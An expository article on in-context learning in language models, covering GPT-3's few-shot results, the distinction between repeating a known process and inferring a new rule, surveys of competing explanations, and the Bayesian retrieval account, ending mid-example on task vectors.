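# In-context learning from examples: repeating a known process or inferring a new transformation

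## How few-shot prompting works, and two kinds of task it is used for

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to adapt to a task from what its prompt contains, without any change to the model itself. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues from a very large body of text, and the prompt is the text that a user gives it to continue. The best-known use of in-context learning is the few-shot prompt, which gives the model a small number of worked examples, each an input with its output. A new input, called the query, follows the examples, and the model has to supply its output. People use such prompts to sort customer reviews, to translate, or to convert records from one format to another. The examples don't have to be in a list. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that a model writing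 a new file for a software repository can match the style of the files already there, without needing a description of that style.

A minimal few-shot prompt looks like this:

```
France -> Paris
Japan -> Tokyo
Kenya -> Nairobi
Peru ->
```

When a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with "Peru", a capable model continues with "Lima", even if the word "capital" never appears. Researchers disagree about how it does this. The model may have repeated something it had already seen, or it may have worked out the relation between each country and its pair and applied it to a new case. Both methods produce "Lima", so the difference matters mainly for tasks that nobody has written down before. A model that can only repeat what it has seen will fail at those tasks, and its wrong answer may look much like a right one.

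### From examples to an answer

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. If it adds "all", the model computes new probabilities, in which "the" now has 0.77. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

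Many tasks can be phrased as a text to continue. To classify a film review, one can end the prompt with "The sentiment is" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. To get a fact, one can write a question followed by "A:". In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely next token, and once it is added to the text, "Darwin" is likely to follow.

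Predicting the word after "Peru ->" requires more than the last token or two. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. At each position in the text, attention compares that position with the earlier ones, scores how relevant each is, and brings in a blend of their information, weighted by relevance. According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), these comparisons let the network retrieve the relevant items from the context. A transformer repeats the operation in layers, each working on the results of the one before. In the capitals prompt, the network predicts the answer at the final arrow, where it can draw on "Peru" just before it, the three earlier arrows, and the names on either side of them.

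Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern these computations. For each token in the training text, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. A few-shot prompt does not change the weights. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting changes only the context and the activations, which are the temporary values the network computes while it processes a text. Two people who send different examples to the same model are using identical weights. If they delete the examples and ask again, the examples no longer affect the output.

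All of this fits into one line. In the notation of Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, slightly simplified, the model draws its output *y* from the distribution

p(y | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

where x₁ to xₖ are the inputs of the *k* examples, y₁ to yₖ are their outputs, *x* is the query, and the vertical bar means "given". If a prompt also contains an instruction, the instruction joins the items to the right of the bar. For an output of several tokens, the probability of the whole is a product: the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on.

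The formula holds however the model arrives at *y*. The model might search the examples for a matching line, recognize a familiar task and answer from memory, or infer a rule. To tell which it does, researchers have to change the examples and observe the effect on the output.

### The GPT-3 experiments

Few-shot prompting became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Until then, the usual way to fit a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. OpenAI had already tried prompts alone on the earlier GPT-2, but the results were poor, with a score of 4% on one set of factual questions. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) asked whether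 a much larger model would do better.

They tested GPT-3 under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition the model received only an instruction in plain language. In the one-shot condition it also received a single example. In the few-shot condition it received as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100, since the model could process no more than 2,048 tokens at a time. For most tasks the researchers drew the examples at random from the task's own training set. Four of the results show how differently examples can act:

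| Task (GPT-3, 2020; % correct) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Adding two numbers of up to three digits | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Recovering a word with symbols inserted between its letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Recovering a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Nobody should read these scores as limits of present models, which are far more capable. The pattern is still instructive.

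On TriviaQA, the examples added about seven points. They helped the model produce facts already stored in its weights in the expected form. They can hardly have added knowledge, because a question and answer about one subject do not contain the answer to a question about another.

In addition, a single worked sum nearly doubled GPT-3's score. No one could learn to add from one sum, so probably GPT-3 could already add to some extent and the example made clear what sort of answer to give. Brown and colleagues checked whether the model had memorized the sums. They searched the training data for 2,000 of the test problems, written in two common forms, and found 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was calculating rather than recalling answers.

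Of the letter tasks, removing inserted symbols comes closest to real learning from the prompt. GPT-3 had to turn strings such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession". It could rarely do so from an instruction alone, but with 100 examples it succeeded two times in three. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learned such tasks at test time, since such strings are unlikely to occur in training data, but they could not be certain. Giving GPT-3 100 examples did not help it restore words spelled backwards, so examples can show a model what to do without making it able to do it. Part of the difficulty in all the letter tasks is that GPT-3 received text in tokens averaging about 0.7 of a word, so it had to break up units whose spelling it never directly saw.

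An example can also show something as simple as how long the answer should be. One of the tests, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. A plain language model gets no indication that exactly one word should follow, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues recast the test as fill-in-the-blank examples, GPT-3's score rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one such example, it fell to 72.5%. They suggested that the model may have needed several examples to recognize the pattern.

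Brown and colleagues introduced the terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot to "remain agnostic" about whether the model learns a new task at the moment of use or recognizes a pattern from training. In discussing the limitations of their work, they described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains examples of exactly the same sort as the prompt. Further along, the model recognizes a known task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns a skill entirely from scratch. They thought GPT-3's place on the spectrum probably varied with the task. In their view, it must have learned translation in pretraining, while unscrambling words and using invented words looked more like new learning.

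Researchers have since defended three main accounts of how few-shot prompting works: the examples help the model retrieve a task it already knows, the model copies patterns from the prompt, or the model runs a learning procedure on the examples. Each account may be right for some prompts and wrong for others, so it helps to distinguish between kinds of task before judging the accounts.

### Replicating and non-replicating tasks

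The reference process is whatever produced the examples in a prompt, such as a person who labelled reviews, a program that converts dates, or a statistical source that emits numbers. A model can do a replicating task by reproducing a process that already appeared in the prompt or in training. A non-replicating task requires the model to infer a transformation from the examples and apply it to inputs whose outputs appear in neither the prompt nor the training data.

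A list of stock codes is about as replicating as a task can be:

```
bolt -> K7
hinge -> R2
valve -> B9
spring -> T4
valve ->
```

The answer, B9, is already in the prompt. The model only has to find the earlier "valve" and repeat what came after it, which is almost exactly what the attention components known as induction heads do. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes functions that consist of separate, arbitrary assignments from functions that express a single relation, such as "the capital of country x". The code list is arbitrary, so if the query were "washer", there would be no correct answer to infer, and a good model should respond that the code is unknown.

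The capitals prompt is also an example of replicating, although "Lima" does not appear in it. Training text often pairs Peru with Lima. The three examples show which fact about Peru is wanted, and the model supplies it from its weights. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) found that models recognized the task on a data set of world capitals even without examples that resembled the query.

Now take a rule that someone has just made up:

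```
14 -> 44
52 -> 28
37 -> 76
61 ->
```

The rule is "swap the two digits and add 3". So 14 becomes 41 and then 44, 52 becomes 25 and then 28, and 37 becomes 73 and then 76. For 61, the steps give 16 and then 19. Copying an output from the prompt would give 44, 28 or 76, all wrong. Recalling facts wouldn't help either, because no known fact connects 61 with 19. A model that answers 19 for the right reason has inferred the unstated rule from the three pairs and applied it to a fourth number.

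The example also shows why one pair is not enough. Taken alone, 14 -> 44 fits "add 30", and it fits "replace the first digit with the second". The pair 52 -> 28 rules out both, since they would give 82 and 22. With three pairs the rule is fixed, provided that one looks only among rules of a simple form. Suppose that the output is *a* times the first digit, plus *b* times the second digit, plus a constant *c*. The examples then require

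a + 4b + c = 44
5a + 2b + c = 28
3a + 7b + c = 76

and the only solution is a = 1, b = 10, c = 3. That is the swap (the second digit moves to the tens place and the first to the units) followed by the addition of 3. Without a restriction to simple forms, the examples settle nothing. A parabola through the same three points, with the numbers treated as plain quantities, gives about −27 for 61. Nobody would propose that answer, but only because people find some rules more natural than others. A model needs some such preference too, and it can only have got it from its training or its design. Even the purest case of inferring a new rule therefore leans on what the model brought along.

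Researchers who want many tasks that require inferring a new transformation often use ARC, a collection of puzzles made of small coloured grids. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes each puzzle as setting a new transformation through only a handful of examples. A solver has to work out which objects, relations and operations matter, then apply the resulting rule to a new grid. The puzzles require little factual knowledge, and every answer can be checked exactly.

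Most real tasks lie between the code list and the invented rule. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) test models on tasks across much of this range. In the simplest, the model has to continue a sequence of random tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. In another, each example is a short string of random tokens followed by the token from one fixed position, say the second. The query contains the right answer, but the model has to infer the position from the examples. A translation test gives pairs such as "cat" and "Katze" and asks for the German for "dog", so the examples indicate which knowledge from pretraining to use. The last test supposes that two countries have swapped capitals. If Canada's capital is now Berlin, then Germany's is Ottawa, an answer that does not appear in the prompt and contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.

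Even the swap-and-add-3 rule is not at the very end of the scale, because reversing digits and adding 3 are both familiar and only the combination is new. Three-digit addition counts as replicating a known process, even though GPT-3 had probably never seen most of the sums in its test, because its training text demonstrates the process many times. The classification depends on whether the process is new, and for a model trained on a large part of the internet, that is usually a judgement of likelihood. Brown and colleagues could search their training data for 2,000 sums, but searching for every text that expresses the same procedure in other words is much harder.

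The terms "replicating" and "non-replicating" describe tasks, not how a model handles them. A model can treat a non-replicating task as a replicating one and get it wrong. For example, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) found in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* that models sometimes copy answers from the examples instead of learning the underlying pattern.

Some prompts are open to both treatments at once. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used one in which the answers to three small calculations happen to count upwards:

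```
8 - 7 -> 1
1 + 1 -> 2
192 - 189 -> 3
68 - 60 ->
```

A model writes 4 if it continues the count and 8 if it does the subtraction. The researchers tested OLMo3-32B on items like this. It is an open model whose developers have released copies saved at many points during pretraining. It got 81% of the items right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues describe the contrast as one between a parrot and an intelligence. That overstates it a little here, since the model already knows subtraction from training and needs no new rule to answer 8. The test shows that one prompt can offer two processes to continue, and that the same model may follow either one a little earlier or later in its training.

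### Task recognition and task learning

"Replicating" and "non-replicating" are descriptive words and not standard terms. The research literature more often uses a neighbouring pair, which Pan and colleagues introduced. Task recognition means that the model uses the examples to identify a known task and its possible outputs, without using how the inputs are paired with the outputs. Task learning means that the model picks up the pairing itself from the examples. Pan and colleagues give task recognition a formal condition. If a model is doing nothing else, then

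p(y | x, the pairs) = p(y | x, the inputs, the outputs)

One version of a few-shot prompt pairs each example input with its output. Another contains the same inputs and outputs but gives no information about which belongs to which. Film reviews together with the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if someone has mixed up the labels.

One can apply the condition to the three prompts by imagining their outputs shuffled. If the capitals are shuffled so that France is paired with Tokyo and Japan with Nairobi, a model that relies on recognition will still answer "Lima". If the stock codes are shuffled, the correct answer for "valve" changes. If the outputs of the invented rule are shuffled, the examples no longer follow a sensible rule.

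| Prompt | Where the answer comes from | Kind of task | What the model needs from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock codes | The prompt | Replicating | The pairing (task learning) |
| Capitals | Training | Replicating | The identity of the task (task recognition) |
| Swap and add 3 | Neither; the model must infer a rule | Non-replicating | The pairing (task learning) |

So the two pairs of terms overlap but do not match exactly. The stock codes require task learning, because only the examples in the prompt connect "valve" with B9, but a model can still complete the task by repetition. An experiment that demonstrates task learning therefore does not by itself show that a model can extend a rule to new inputs. In a classification test, every label normally appears in the prompt, so the model may be matching the query to its most similar example and repeating that example's label.

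Pan and colleagues also noted that a model that appears to learn a new mapping might be tracing the pattern back to concepts from pretraining, and they conceded that one could regard this as an advanced form of task recognition. With the swap-and-add-3 rule, for example, the model may already have a stock of operations on numbers, and the examples may only select two of them. Whether to call this recognizing or learning depends on how large a unit counts as a known task. The rule is new if whole rules count, but if single operations count, hardly anything is ever new, for people or for models. Brown and colleagues similarly observed in 2020 that it is unclear what humans learn from scratch and what they owe to earlier demonstrations.

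### Wider meanings of in-context learning

Lampinen and colleagues propose a definition of in-context learning that extends far beyond few-shot prompts: any sequence task in which earlier context improves later predictions involves a kind of in-context learning. Their test compares the best possible predictor given everything so far with the best possible predictor given only the present item and its place in the sequence. If the predictor with the context can do better, there is something to learn in context. Following an instruction, playing a role and continuing a series of measurements all meet this standard. Even a simple case like grammatical agreement does: in "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", a model has to keep track of the plural "boys" to predict "feed" instead of "feeds". On this view, the few-shot prompt is a narrow special case in which inputs and outputs are parallel. They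 acknowledge that such a wide definition may seem to make the term meaningless, but reply that the simple and complex cases may share mechanisms or interfere with one another, which is a reason to study them together.

*Nested Learning* (2025) adopts a similarly general definition, in which a model adapts to and learns from whatever context it has. Niu and colleagues note that an influential line of work on copying has defined in-context learning very narrowly, as little more than the ability to replicate patterns from the context. *CL-bench* (2026) uses "in-context learning" only for picking up task patterns from examples, and "context learning" for acquiring new knowledge from a supplied text. Some apparent disagreements about whether models "really" learn in context are differences in definition.

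In November 2026, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues reported in *Video models are in-context learners* that two commercial video generators, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, improve when their prompts contain examples, as language models do. For one test they invented a rule for scrambling colours: the new red value is 255 minus the old blue, green stays the same, and the new blue is the old red shifted by 128, wrapping round at 256. Every prompt stated the rule in words, with or without examples. Without examples, Omni 1.1's error on still images was worse in almost every prompt format than if it had left the picture unchanged. One example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 formats tried for still images, and four examples reduced it further in 28 of them.

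When the rule was invented, an example that showed only the finished picture, without the original, helped nearly as much as a complete pair. A finished picture alone cannot reveal which colour turned into which, so much of the benefit must have come from seeing what the result should look like. That is closer to task recognition, even though an invented rule looks like a clear case of a non-replicating task. Hochlehnert and colleagues link the large gain from a first example to task recognition and the slower gains from further examples to task learning, but they caution that such curves cannot separate the two without controlled comparisons.

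## What surveys of the research report

Researchers have run many controlled comparisons since 2020, and several groups have surveyed the results. The surveys are useful to newcomers mainly because they sort the explanations, which go by a confusing number of names. The reviewers admit that the surveys do not settle which explanation is right.

### Factors that change performance

The broadest is *A Survey on In-context Learning* by Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), which appeared in revised form at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, in November 2024. Its formal definition treats in-context learning as a choice among candidate answers. Take a query *x*, candidates y₁ to yₘ, and a context *C* that holds the examples and perhaps an instruction. A scoring function *f* gives each candidate a score, and the prediction is the candidate with the highest one:

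ŷ = the yⱼ for which f(yⱼ, C, x) is largest

Experimenters can choose among several scoring functions to compare candidate answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The direct method uses the probability of the answer given everything before it. The perplexity method inserts each candidate and compares the probability of the entire text, including the examples. The channel method uses the probability of the query given the label. Dong and colleagues rate the direct method as the fastest and the channel method as the least sensitive to a change of examples. Two papers that use different scoring functions can therefore report different scores for the same model on the same task.

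Surveys divide the factors that affect in-context learning performance into those that act during pretraining and those in the prompt. The pretraining factors are the mix of data sources, the number of different tasks, the size of the model, and whether words appear in clusters or evenly spread. The prompt factors are the format, the set of possible labels, the kind of inputs, the order of the examples, and their similarity to the query. The surveys report conflicting findings on whether the examples must pair inputs with the correct outputs.

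Dong and colleagues also ran a small experiment comparing three methods of choosing examples on five tasks. One method takes the examples most similar to the query, another looks for a diverse and representative set, and the third picks the arrangement that lets the model encode the labels most compactly. On GPT-2, the best method averaged 54.4 points and the worst 34.9. On Llama 3, a much newer model, the best and worst averages were 71.5 and 70.5. Dong and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the model, since the compact-encoding method won on GPT-2 and similarity won on the other three models. Their figures also suggest that the choice matters less for newer models on average, though not on every task. For example, Qwen2, another newer model, scored between 51.6 and 68.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, depending on the method.

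Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, look only at the examples and what affects their use. They count similarity to the query, diversity and informativeness as good qualities. The "bad" factors are sensitivity to order and misleading regularities, such as a label that happens to go with long inputs. In one experiment they cite, researchers tried all 24 orders of four examples, and for 9 of 30 sets even the best order did worse than a random baseline. They class model size and the number of examples as "debatable".

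### Kinds of explanation

Much of the survey by Dong and colleagues concerns technique. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) focuses on explanation and analysis. It lists about 50 studies, roughly half theoretical and half empirical, and divides the theoretical ones into four groups.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability identify which components of a network do which job. Their best-known discovery about in-context learning is the induction head. A second group trains transformers on regression, which means predicting numbers from numbers, and compares their answers with those of standard statistical methods. A third group investigates whether the network's computation resembles gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts its weights in small steps to reduce error. A fourth group takes a Bayesian approach and treats the examples as evidence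 about a hidden concept that produced the text.

These groups overlap considerably. The regression and gradient-descent studies are mostly about one hypothesis, that the model runs a learning procedure on the examples. The regression experiments show what a model can learn, and the gradient-descent studies propose how it might do so. Researchers disagree about the procedure. Some find that faster procedures match the model better than gradient descent does, and others find only a weak resemblance to gradient descent in realistic models.

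Zhou and colleagues group the empirical studies by the factor tested: the pretraining data, the model, the order of the examples, or the pairing of inputs with labels. They found that some results contradict each other. Two studies linked better performance to terms that are frequent in the pretraining data, while another found that text with rare words contributes more. Zhou and colleagues attribute these contradictions to the number of variables an experimenter would have to control. In their view, most existing conclusions rest on correlations, so a factor that seems to improve in-context learning may only be correlated with the actual cause.

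### Skill recognition and skill learning

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, organize the field by whether pretraining exposed the model to the process that generated the examples. They call such a process a data generation function, and they call each function the model has acquired a skill. In skill recognition, the model uses the examples to select a function it already has, while in skill learning it acquires a new function from them.

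They describe skill recognition with a Bayesian formula:

p(y | prompt) = ∫ p(y | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each concept corresponds to one function from pretraining. The term p(concept | prompt) is the probability of that concept given the examples, and p(y | concept, prompt) is the probability of an answer if the concept is the right one. The integral averages the second term over all concepts, weighted by the first. In the capitals prompt, "capital of" gets a high weight and "currency of" almost none. "Largest city in" fits France, Japan and Kenya just as well, but it also leads to Lima, so the answer doesn't depend on which of the two is right.

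To study skill learning, researchers usually build an artificial setting. For each sequence, they draw a random function *f* and write out x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. They train a network from scratch to predict each output from the pairs before it. They can then test the network on functions that were not used in training and measure the error exactly, which nobody can do with ordinary text.

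Mao and colleagues present their distinction as a wider version of the one between task recognition and task learning. The older distinction depends on behaviour, which experimenters test by changing the labels and seeing whether performance drops. The newer one depends on where the function came from. The list of stock codes requires task learning, but whether it also requires skill learning depends on how the function is defined. It does if the function is the assignment of codes to parts, which is new, but not if the function is "repeat whatever followed this word last time", which any language model has already learned in training.

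The same ambiguity affects the survey's main conclusion. Suppose a network has trained only on straight lines through zero, such as y = 2x and y = 5x. A prompt with 1 -> 7 and 2 -> 14 calls for y = 7x, which may be a new line but belongs to a familiar class. A prompt with 1 -> 1, 2 -> 4 and 3 -> 9 calls for a square, which is outside the class. Mao and colleagues propose to detect skill learning by testing models on functions from outside the pretraining class. Yet they conclude from the studies reviewed that models learn new functions only within that class, and that outside it they select among the functions they know. These studies therefore contain no skill learning by the proposed test, but plenty of it if learning a new member of a known class is enough. The looser standard is more useful because it separates a network that has stored particular lines from one that can fit any line.

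The surveys also mention skill composition, in which a model combines functions it already has into a more complicated one. They associate this with larger models and with prompts that bring out intermediate steps. The swap-and-add-3 rule would fit better here than under either main heading.

Mao and colleagues further suggest that models rely on skill learning for easy tasks and on skill recognition for hard ones. Their evidence is that wrong labels in the examples reduce accuracy on relatively easy tasks but have little effect on difficult ones. This is the older behavioural test, which cannot show whether the function was new to the model.

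### Where the surveys agree and differ

Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) discuss in-context learning as one of many topics in *Beyond the Black Box*, which covers language models from data preparation to evaluation. They ask whether a prompt locates a task within what the model learned in pretraining, or whether the network carries out something like gradient descent on the examples. Researchers in what they call the representation camp favour the first explanation, retrieval, while those in the algorithmic camp favour gradient descent or a similar procedure. They also name an empirical camp, defined by its method of running experiments without starting from a theory rather than by a rival explanation. Gan and colleagues write that the mechanism "still remains an open question".

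| Survey | Main groups of explanations | Where induction heads appear |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Functional modules; Bayesian view; gradient descent view; other views | Functional modules |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mechanistic interpretability; regression; gradient descent; Bayesian inference | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Mao and colleagues | Skill recognition; skill learning | A possible source of skill learning |
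| Gan and colleagues | Algorithmic camp; representation camp; empirical camp | A separate chapter on prompt design |

All four groups of reviewers consider the mechanism unclear and trace the ability to something in pretraining. Their categories differ because they sort the research by different criteria: the part of the network, the mathematics, the origin of the function, or the outlook of the researchers. For example, a 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues proves that transformers can choose among several standard statistical methods to suit the examples. Zhou and colleagues list it under mechanistic interpretability, Mao and colleagues under skill learning, and Gan and colleagues in the algorithmic camp.

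The classification of induction heads varies even more. These heads copy text from the prompt, yet Mao and colleagues discuss them as a possible source of skill learning. That makes sense if skill learning includes learning any pairing from the prompt, but much less sense if it means inferring a rule that extends to new inputs.

Bayesian explanations and learning procedures also overlap more than the surveys' separate headings suggest. Mao and colleagues argue that the mathematics of either can describe both skill recognition and skill learning. If the concepts in the Bayesian formula include every possible straight line, then weighing them against the evidence amounts to fitting a line. Yao, Jia and colleagues make a related argument in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a July 2026 review that compares in-context learning with older statistical methods whose parameters vary with circumstances.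 In each case a context *c* determines adapted parameters θ(c), and the prediction is f(x; θ(c)). They prove that adjusting the parameters explicitly and routing information through a fixed network are equivalent under restrictive conditions, including fixed features and a linear final step. Both then reduce to kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts an output from known outputs using the similarity between inputs. The proof shows that two seemingly rival accounts can describe the same calculation, but it does not establish that a large language model works this way.

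Other work from 2026 has not answered the question. An appendix to *The Illusion of Replacement* (August 2026) reviews the theory for regression, the setting with the strongest results. It reports evidence that transformers can fail at regression when the prompts do not resemble those in training, and it calls the theory "not settled even for the function classes where it is reported to succeed".

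### What the surveys cannot show

The four surveys draw on the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be. All four discuss Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, Garg and colleagues' regression experiments, and Min and colleagues' experiments with random labels, all from 2021 or 2022.

Most of the models in those papers are also old or very small. Mao and colleagues note that most studies of function learning use transformers with fewer than six layers, trained only on artificial sequences. Zhou and colleagues list 25 theoretical studies, 11 of them on regression, and the most recent GPT model they name for any study is GPT-3.5. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that many of the papers they cover did not use up-to-date models. Now that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are common, the models studied differ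 even more from the models people use. Gan and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that examples do not help reasoning models when they reason at length. If that holds generally, much of the older advice about choosing and ordering examples applies to a kind of model that fewer people use.

These surveys describe which papers found an effect and which did not. None is a meta-analysis, which would convert each study's result to a common measure of effect size and combine them, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. The surveys therefore show that researchers disagree about random labels, but not how large the effect is on average, or how much of the disagreement comes from differences between models, tasks and scoring methods. Combining the results would be hard in any case. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports an effect size of 10.98 for one small model, when the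 usual threshold for "very large" is 1.2, and warns readers not to take the number literally because the model's scores without examples hardly varied.

The surveys provide three explanations worth testing. The model may retrieve a known task, copy from the prompt, or run a learning procedure on the examples. Yuan (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, a brief conference review, names all three, and they recur under various headings in the longer surveys. Retrieval appears as the Bayesian view, the representation camp and skill recognition. Copying appears in the work on induction heads, and the learning procedure appears in the studies of regression and gradient descent.

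## The view that examples retrieve a task the model already knows

If the examples only tell the model which known task the user wants, that would explain why a few are often enough. Three pairs of English and French words are enough to show a French speaker that someone wants a translation, though they couldn't teach anyone French. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) set out the most developed version of the retrieval view, the Bayesian account, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Zhou and colleagues credit them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way.

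### How examples select a task

Xie and colleagues attribute the ability of a model trained only to predict text to infer tasks to the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that infers that the text is a biography can predict the next words better. They call the hidden property that makes a document coherent a concept. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model can make the same kind of inference, which makes "Polish" a likely continuation.

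In this account a task is a concept, and pretraining leaves the model with a prior, which is a probability for each task before any examples arrive. Bayes' rule says how the examples change it:

p(task | examples) = p(examples | task) × p(task) / p(examples)

The denominator is the same for every task, so it cancels when one compares two of them. If the examples are also independent of each other given the task, each one simply multiplies the odds:

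odds of B to A after n examples = p(B)/p(A) × p(e₁ | B)/p(e₁ | A) × … × p(eₙ | B)/p(eₙ | A)

Suppose task A has a prior of 0.9 and task B a prior of 0.1, so the odds of B start at 1 to 9. Each example has probability 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B, so it multiplies the odds of B by 4.

| Examples | Odds of B to A | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
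| 2 | 16 : 9 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 : 9 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1,024 : 9 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's prediction averages over both tasks instead of relying on B alone. If B gives a certain answer with probability 0.9 and A gives it with probability 0.05, then after three examples the model gives that answer with probability 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.05, or about 0.80. *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a 2024 paper, reports that language models can learn several tasks in context "in superposition", meaning at the same time.

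The model can never choose a task C that fits the examples perfectly but has a prior of zero, because its odds stay at zero however many times they are multiplied by 4. A very small prior can be overcome. If C started at one in a million and A held all the rest, ten examples that each multiplied its odds by 4 would put C slightly ahead. A model whose prior doesn't include the invented rule "swap the two digits and add 3" could only blend the answers of the rules it does have. The retrieval view therefore implies that few-shot prompting will fail on a task that is really new, and a clear success on such a task would count against the view.

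The table also shows that examples can make the task less clear at first. With no examples, the model gives A a probability of 90%, but after two it gives B only 64%. In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) measure a prompt's ambiguity as 1 minus the probability of the most likely task. Here it rises from 0.10 to 0.36 before falling to 0.12. They argue that an earlier theory wrongly implied that examples always reduce ambiguity because it neglected unequal priors. Their own proof requires a limit on how much more common one task can be than another. A temporary rise in ambiguity might explain why GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none, although Xie and colleagues, who saw similar dips in their own experiments, suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar format is distracting.

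### What the theory assumes, and a small test of it

The joins between examples in a real prompt complicate this arithmetic. A biography almost never goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join is improbable text and adds noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more information about the right concept than is lost at the joins. Longer examples help because the words of the input are evidence, as is the pairing of input with output. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is one of those in pretraining.

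To test the theory, the researchers generated an artificial training set of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from only five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. Small transformers trained on this text learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Extra examples brought no improvement when the researchers trained on a single concept. They also brought none when a model trained on all five was prompted with examples from new concepts, as expected if the model gives those concepts a prior probability of zero.

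That last result is weaker support than it appears, because training on only five concepts gives a network little pressure to learn anything more general than how to choose among them. Small models trained on many more tasks can behave differently. The experiments also departed from the simple arithmetic, in which multiplying the odds gives the same result in any order. When the researchers rearranged the same four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points.

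### Signs of retrieval in large models

If the examples only help the model identify a task, damaging some of the evidence should do limited harm as long as enough remains. This fits well with the finding that models often do nearly as well when the labels in the examples are random. The Stanford AI Lab, in an article defending the theory, adds evidence about word frequency. Researchers gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, problems in addition, multiplication and unit conversion. It did much better on problems whose numbers and units were common in its training text, even when the prompt disguised the operation, as in "What is 3 # 4?". A model that had learned multiplication as a general procedure should be about as good with rare numbers as with common ones. But the result is a correlation, and the model could also be identifying the right operation and then handling rare numbers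 less accurately.

More direct support comes from varying how well the examples separate the candidate tasks. The capitals prompt also fits "largest city in", but for the USA the two rules give different answers, Washington and New York. Either "Australia -> Sydney" or "Turkey -> Istanbul" would rule out capitals. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, applied this idea to a task that asks for the sport associated with a country. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, got 20% of the answers right with eight examples that several rules could explain, and 60% with eight examples of distinctive national sports. Since the number of examples was the same, the difference came from how much each one revealed about the rule. But a learning procedure would also benefit from more informative examples, so this result does not favour retrieval over learning.

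It is doubtful that large models follow Bayes' rule in any strict sense. If a Bayesian reasoner estimates that the next item in a series will be red with probability 0.6, and the order of the items carries no information, then its prediction for the item after that, averaged over what the next item might be, must also be 0.6. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that other researchers found in 2024 that language models violate this property, and argued that the models' in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. The finding counts against strict Bayesian inference, but a model could still retrieve known tasks while weighing the evidence badly.

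### One internal vector that stands for a task

The Bayesian account describes what a model's answers should be, but not how a network would produce them. In 2023, two groups independently found an apparent representation of the selected task inside language models. A transformer represents each token at every layer as a vector, a long list of numbers, and both groups showed that a single vector can transfer a task from one prompt to another.

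Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, began with a prompt like this:

```
Apple -> Red
Lime -> Green
Plum ->
```

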